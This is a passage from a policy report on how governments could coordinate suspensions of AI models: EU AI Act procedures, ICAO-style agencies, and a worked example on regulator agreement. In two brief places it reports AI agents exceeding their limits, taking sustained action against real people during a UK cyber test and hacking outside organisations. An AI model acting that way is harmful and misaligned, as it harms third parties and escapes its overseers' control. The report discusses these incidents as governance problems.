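The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, AI systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The published lists of participants in the second and third exercises do not name the United States, which is a serious gap because many of the leading developers are American.

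The United States remained in the network. Its testing centre, CAISI, hosted the other members in San Diego in December 2025. NIST (2026), CAISI's parent agency, reported a preliminary consensus on automated testing and said CAISI would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

In July 2026 the members met in Seoul, having completed their first guidance on good practice for independent evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the guidance covers how to choose what to test, how to make results comparable, how to draw out a model's full abilities, and how to keep records and fix problems. The paper's description includes no test result at which a regulator should suspend a model, and no commitment by members to act on one another's findings. Further guidance, particularly on agents, was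 still to come.

A wider group would agree more slowly. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three possible groups for setting common standards. It rates a small group of like-minded states high on speed and expertise but low on legitimacy, and a global group the other way round. It places a group built around the United States and China in the middle on speed and legitimacy. The paper describes this last group as best suited to standards that build mutual trust, such as plans for responding to incidents. Such standards are closer to what a suspension needs than agreed safety thresholds, which the paper assigns to the like-minded states.

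Relying on one excellent tester would also be risky. In August 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had taken sustained action against real people during one of its own cyber tests. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most testing only around the start of October. A country that depended on those tests would have gone without them for weeks.

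### The EU's procedure for spreading a suspension

The AI Act lets one country act first and then gives the others a limited time to object. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's text of the Act as amended in July 2026, sets out the steps.

Under Article 79 of the EU's AI Act, a national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, must evaluate an AI system if it has good reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. If the system breaks the Act's rules, the authority orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't, the authority must take provisional measures in its national market, which can include a ban. It then notifies the Commission and the other member states of the fault, the risk and the company's arguments.

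The Commission and the other members have three months to object. If nobody does, the Act treats the measure as justified, and the other authorities must restrict the system too. If somebody objects, Article 81 gives the Commission six months from the original notice to decide. Either every member then restricts the system or the first one lifts its measure. For practices that Article 5 prohibits, the periods are 30 and 60 days.

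Under the AI Act, a national authority that does not object in time to another member state's suspension of an AI system is bound by that decision. Aviation has no equivalent rule. Article 33 of the Chicago Convention normally requires countries to accept one another's certificates, but not one another's suspensions. When Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023, before the AI Act was adopted, other European authorities could open inquiries and leave the service running.

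The procedure is much slower than the MAX grounding was. But users in the first country are protected in the meantime, and other authorities can take their own measures sooner.

Articles 79 and 81 have applied since 2 August 2026, but the amendment postponed many of the rules that authorities would enforce under them. The requirements for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, authorities will mostly have to base national measures on the prohibitions in Article 5 or the transparency duties in Article 50. One of those prohibitions, on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect only on 2 December 2026.

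Article 82 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems that comply with the Act but are still dangerous. A national authority can require the company to remove the risk, and the Commission then decides whether the measure was justified. The Act sets no fixed deadline for that decision.

The best-known chatbots mostly fall outside the national procedure. Article 75 now gives the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces much of the Act, exclusive power over ChatGPT and most other systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model. The office has the same power over systems built into very large online platforms, such as Grok on X. A national authority worried about one of these systems can send the office a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers. Italy could still act against ChatGPT under the GDPR.

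The Commission also has sole power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models themselves, under Article 88. It can demand documents (Article 91), examine the model and its source code (Article 92), and request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93). Under Article 101, which has applied since 2 August 2026, a provider that fails to comply can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's obligations.

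The AI Office began by requesting information from OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations, as Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, disclosed in October 2026. The office had found the documents that the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, as Constantin (2026) notes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. Even if the Commission ordered an American model withdrawn, the order would apply only to the European market, and users elsewhere would keep the model unless the company decided otherwise.

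### Should countries follow the home state or act alone?

Suppose that ten regulators can each test the same hosted model. Each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound model and a 70% chance of detecting a real fault, and their errors are independent. The table uses these made-up figures to compare four rules for stopping the model everywhere.

| Who can stop the model everywhere | Chance of stopping a sound model | Chance of missing a real fault |
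|---|---|---|
| One designated regulator | 5% | 30% |
| Any one of the ten | 40% | 0.0006% |
| Any two of the ten, in agreement | 9% | 0.014% |
| Any three of the ten, in agreement | 1.2% | 0.16% |

The chance that all ten regulators correctly stay quiet is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60%, so the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is the remaining 40%. In about 32% of cases exactly one regulator does so, and a rule that requires two to agree eliminates those cases, leaving about 9%. The same rule misses a real fault only if at least nine of the ten regulators overlook it.

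Deferring entirely to the home state works badly here because it misses three in ten real faults. Letting any country stop the model everywhere causes too many false stops. Requiring two regulators to agree is much better than either, although it still causes more false stops than relying on a single regulator. Requiring three to agree misses fewer real faults and causes fewer false stops than a single regulator would.

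Host states rarely have the power to stop a model everywhere, so the 40% figure applies only if companies respond to any one country's order by withdrawing worldwide. If each order applies only in the country that issued it, a false alarm cuts off access only there. But a country that relies only on its own regulator still misses 30% of real faults. It benefits from the other nine regulators' work only if it learns what they found and is prepared to act on it.

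The example also leaves out the harm a fault can do while one regulator waits for a second to agree. If the fault is already hurting people, that is a good reason to let the first regulator suspend the model in its own country while others check for themselves.

The weakest assumption is that regulators err independently, because they often work from the same information. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) describes them as unable to observe a model's capabilities directly, so they act on public signals, incident reports and media coverage. If all ten rely on one benchmark that fails to detect a fault, all ten miss it. If regulators are completely dependent in this way in half of all cases, the two-regulator rule misses about 15% of real faults, roughly a thousand times as many as it would if they erred independently. Something similar happened when the MAX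 first entered service, because other regulators had relied on the FAA's review and missed what it had missed about MCAS.

Mutual recognition is difficult because regulators need common tests to understand one another's results, but the more their tests overlap, the less a second opinion adds. The network's guidance would be most useful if members standardised how they report results and kept some variety in what they test.

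Imitation causes the opposite problem. If a second regulator agrees simply because the first has acted, the two-regulator rule works like the rule that lets any single regulator stop the model, and false stops climb back towards 40%. The regulators that grounded the MAX before the FAA did were right. But most of them had the same few public facts, and each new grounding made it more awkward for the remaining countries to keep the plane flying, so there were far fewer independent judgments than orders. A second regulator's agreement is worth much more if that regulator has run its own test or seen evidence that the first one lacked.

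## What could an AI agency modelled on ICAO do in a suspension?

An AI agency modelled on ICAO could help governments coordinate a suspension but could not order one, because ICAO cannot ground aircraft. In Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), David Heffernan and Rachel Schwartz count this limit among ICAO's weaknesses. They argue that bureaucracy and politics among its 193 member states slow its response to urgent safety problems. ICAO has most of its influence between emergencies, and much of the pressure to comply with its rules comes from other governments.

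### How ICAO gets countries to comply

ICAO's technical panels draft its safety standards. The Air Navigation Commission, whose 19 members are nominated by member states, reviews each draft and sends it to the 36-state ICAO Council. If two-thirds of the Council approve, every member state has three months to object. The standard takes effect four months after the Council adopts it, unless a majority of member states object.

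A state can still decline to follow the standard. Under Article 38 of the Chicago Convention, it must then immediately notify ICAO of the differences between its own rules and the standard, according to ICAO's *Formulation and Implementation of Standards and Recommended Practices (SARPs)*. When ICAO amends an existing standard, a state that won't change its rules has 60 days to report this.

The legal scholar Jianyun Huang, in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), credits Article 38 with the near-universal adoption of ICAO's standards, because states comply when their peers can see what they do. But Venezuela reminded ICAO's members in a working paper that their own Assembly and Council had found states' notifications of their differences from the standards "often not wholly satisfactory". A state that never reports its differences appears in the records to have none.

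ICAO's auditors work through a standard list of questions about a country's aviation laws, staff, inspections and enforcement, and each failed question lowers the country's score. ICAO announced in July 2026 that the worldwide average had reached 69% in 2025. In the audits of 2022 to 2024, countries did worst at resolving safety problems they had already identified, an ability that a suspension depends on. They averaged 57% in this area, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*.

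The audits are also slow. ICAO carried out 20 audits and related checks in 2025, and seven others were postponed, according to its *USOAP Insight* (2026). It recorded 2,862 findings and closed 985. At 20 checks a year, ICAO would need almost ten years to reach every member once, although it carried out nearly 100 in the previous three years.

National regulators impose the penalties. According to Almond, the FAA began assessing foreign regulators against ICAO's standards after a Colombian airliner ran out of fuel and crashed near New York in 1990, and ICAO later modelled its own audits on that programme. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* explains that the agency assesses a country's ability to oversee its airlines, not the individual airlines. A country that fails loses some access to the American market.

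Mexico failed the FAA's safety assessment in May 2021. Its airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones, and American airlines could no longer sell seats on Mexican flights under their own names, according to the FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Announces Results of Mexico’s Safety Assessment* (2021). Mexico regained its rating in September 2023. The EU instead bans individual airlines with serious safety deficiencies.

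### The International AI Organization

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Its International AI Organization would set minimum standards with national regulators and certify the jurisdictions that met them. National regulators would remain responsible for certifying companies and models, and the organisation would check that the regulators had adequate laws and could enforce them. A country without the staff to supervise its AI companies could ask the organisation to monitor them on its behalf.

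Two trade restrictions would give the certificate its value. Members could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and they could stop exporting specialised chips and other AI inputs to those jurisdictions. The organisation could also make imposing these restrictions a condition of certification, so that a member that refused would risk losing its own certificate. Without that condition, a government needs political will to punish a country that breaks an agreement, and it is tempted to leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues concede that the arrangement could break down if one of a few very large markets left.

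They also sketch what a certified country's laws might contain. Developers would need a licence for models trained with more than about 10^24 computing operations, and large data centres could not rent computing power to unlicensed companies. The regulator would control access to models after release, so it could legally suspend a hosted model.

### What certification would settle in an emergency

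If the organisation had existed when the US government issued its order on Fable 5 in June 2026, the United States would probably have held a certificate. Other governments would then have known which American agency supervised AI developers, and that it had the staff and legal powers to do so. But they could not have learned from the certificate whether Fable 5 was dangerous, or whether Washington was acting for safety or political reasons.

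The MAX crisis shows the risk of relying on a country's general record. In the spring of 2019 the United States had an ICAO score of about 97% for airworthiness oversight, against a world average of 79%, according to figures Almond collected. Yet the FAA misjudged the MAX. Even if an audit establishes that a regulator has good laws and enough engineers, the regulator can still get a particular decision wrong.

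Withdrawing a country's certificate would be a poor response to one bad model. It would penalise every AI company there, and the Mexican example suggests that restoring the certificate could take years. Few governments would decertify the United States anyway, because they would lose access to many of the best models. In 2019 foreign regulators stopped trusting the FAA's judgment on the MAX but let airlines keep flying Boeing's other aircraft.

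Countries can react faster when they restrict the specific danger. In 2015 Britain stopped all flights to and from Sharm el-Sheikh in Egypt after a charter flight from there to Russia crashed in the Sinai desert. Trager and colleagues use the case to show how a decision between two countries works within an international framework. Other governments can review the first decision and make their own, while ICAO can investigate and propose improvements. AI certification would be most useful in the same supporting role, since it could ensure in advance that each country had a regulator able to act and to answer questions.

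### What governments and companies proposed in 2026

OpenAI's leaders made several proposals for an international AI body in 2026. In February its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes, and said the new body should be able to respond rapidly as circumstances changed (Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026)). In May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping, OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company would support a US-led body with China as a member (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026)).

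In July Altman named aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the IAEA as models for an international AI forum. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reports that the forum would bring together governments and independent experts, set standards and assess risks. It would also make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". Altman left enforcement open and proposed no procedure for suspensions. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the leading democracies should accept the companies' offer to help set standards only if governments and civil society take part and the results are enforceable.

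China's membership is also uncertain. Two weeks after Altman's appeal, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented American laws as groundwork for a US-led global framework and for "a democratic vision for AI". That description is unlikely to encourage China to join.

China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, in July 2025, and it was founded in Shanghai a year later. Its members are states, China is its sponsor, and the current American administration seems unlikely to join. Huang's article for Völkerrechtsblog proposes giving it a treaty with binding safety standards, compliance monitoring and incident reporting. Even this proposal, which is one scholar's design and not the organisation's charter, contains no procedure for suspending an AI system.

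The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, comes closest to something governments could use in a suspension. Its signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include six countries, among them France and Canada, and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the text sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

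Two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). All UN members could presumably take part. The framework does not exist yet, so countries can still negotiate its role in a suspension.

### Four jobs for an agency

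An agency could keep a public register naming the developer, the home state and a responsible official for each widely used AI system. Such a register would have given Italy's regulator an official to contact about DeepSeek, which denied that European law applied to it. A substantially fine-tuned version of a system would need its own entry so that other countries knew whom to ask. The home state should have duties under the register but not sole authority over the system, since the FAA was wrong about the MAX.

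Circulating alerts would be the easiest first job, because it requires little trust and no common safety standard. A government that suspended a system would tell the agency within hours which versions were affected, what fault it suspected, how strong its evidence was and what law it had used, and the agency would pass this to every member. Even a two-paragraph notice would have been better than what allied governments got in June 2026.

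Alerts can also be falsely reassuring, as the FAA's March 2019 notice about the MAX was. The agency should therefore accept alerts from host states as well and circulate them without endorsing them.

Sharing the evidence itself would be more valuable but much harder. Trager and colleagues describe how the IAEA dealt with a similar problem after the Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq. The agency began to consider information from national intelligence services, which feared that sharing it would expose their sources. IAEA staff signed confidentiality agreements, only a few of them saw the material, and governments could brief the director general privately. The IAEA could still check what governments told it for itself.

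An AI agency could handle a dangerous test result in the same way, by letting a few cleared specialists try to reproduce the fault and tell members whether they had succeeded. But it could only examine what a government chose to submit. Commerce did not give even Anthropic a full account of its concerns about Fable 5, so it would have been unlikely to give one to an international agency. Sharing evidence is more likely to work for ordinary safety faults than for suspected espionage.

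A joint review of the restart would be easier to organise, because officials have more time once a system is off. The panel of regulators that examined the MAX's certification in 2019 is a useful precedent, though it did not decide when the aircraft could fly again. The government that suspended an AI system would publish the conditions for the system's return, and specialists from several countries would test the repair. Each country would then decide for itself whether to allow the system back. After the Fable 5 suspension, a joint review might have given allied countries some of the information about future models that Anthropic promised to the US government.

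The panel would need members on standby and a short deadline, because Fable 5 was offline for less than three weeks. Its advice should not be binding, because if every participating country had a veto, any one of them could keep a repaired model switched off for commercial or political reasons.

### Objections and replies

Great-power rivalry is the most serious obstacle. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the permanent members of the UN Security Council have broadly shared interests in aviation and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but diverging interests in AI. A government might use the agency to learn about a rival's most advanced companies. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, describes the United States and China as moving further apart by August 2026.

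Altman replies that rivals have cooperated on dangerous technology before, since the IAEA was set up in 1957 while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals. This is only partly convincing, because both superpowers wanted to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. A better reply is that some of the four jobs don't require very friendly relations. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest starting with a few major players. If the United States and China end up in separate organisations, those organisations could still exchange alerts about a fault that threatens users in both countries.

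To protect trade secrets, the proposal leaves inspections of the leading companies to their own governments, so that international staff never see most of the secrets. This makes host states dependent on the home regulator, which troubled EASA in 2019. The IAEA's confidentiality rules offer a compromise, although Trager and colleagues expect the leading countries to withhold some information anyway.

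AI also changes faster than aircraft do. A standard that spends months in committee may describe models that nobody uses any more, and a threshold based on computing power becomes outdated as developers learn to build more capable models with less of it. During the Fable 5 suspension Anthropic trained a new filter, so the product under review changed before the review was over. An agency can avoid much of this by standardising procedures first. It could specify what an alert must contain and require test reports to identify the exact version tested, and neither rule would need rewriting for each new model. Technical limits would, so a small expert group would probably have to act on them faster than ICAO's Council does.

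Critics can point out that ICAO cannot compel anyone and that an AI agency would have the same problem. According to SiliconANGLE, inspectors can examine an aircraft, but outsiders rarely see the data centres where developers train their models. This lack of access matters less in a suspension than in supervising training, because any government can check whether a public chatbot still answers its citizens. However, it cannot easily tell whether the developer still uses the model internally.

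The usual reply is that countries can enforce the rules by restricting market access, and Trager and colleagues cite research finding that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to achieve their aims. For AI, this works best when a large market puts pressure on a small developer's country. The FAA could restrict Mexican airlines with little disruption to American travellers, but a small country that shut out American AI models would mostly hurt itself. Altman's forum would increase this imbalance because countries would have to follow its rules to get the technology. The United States would gain considerable power over host states, which would have very little over it in return.
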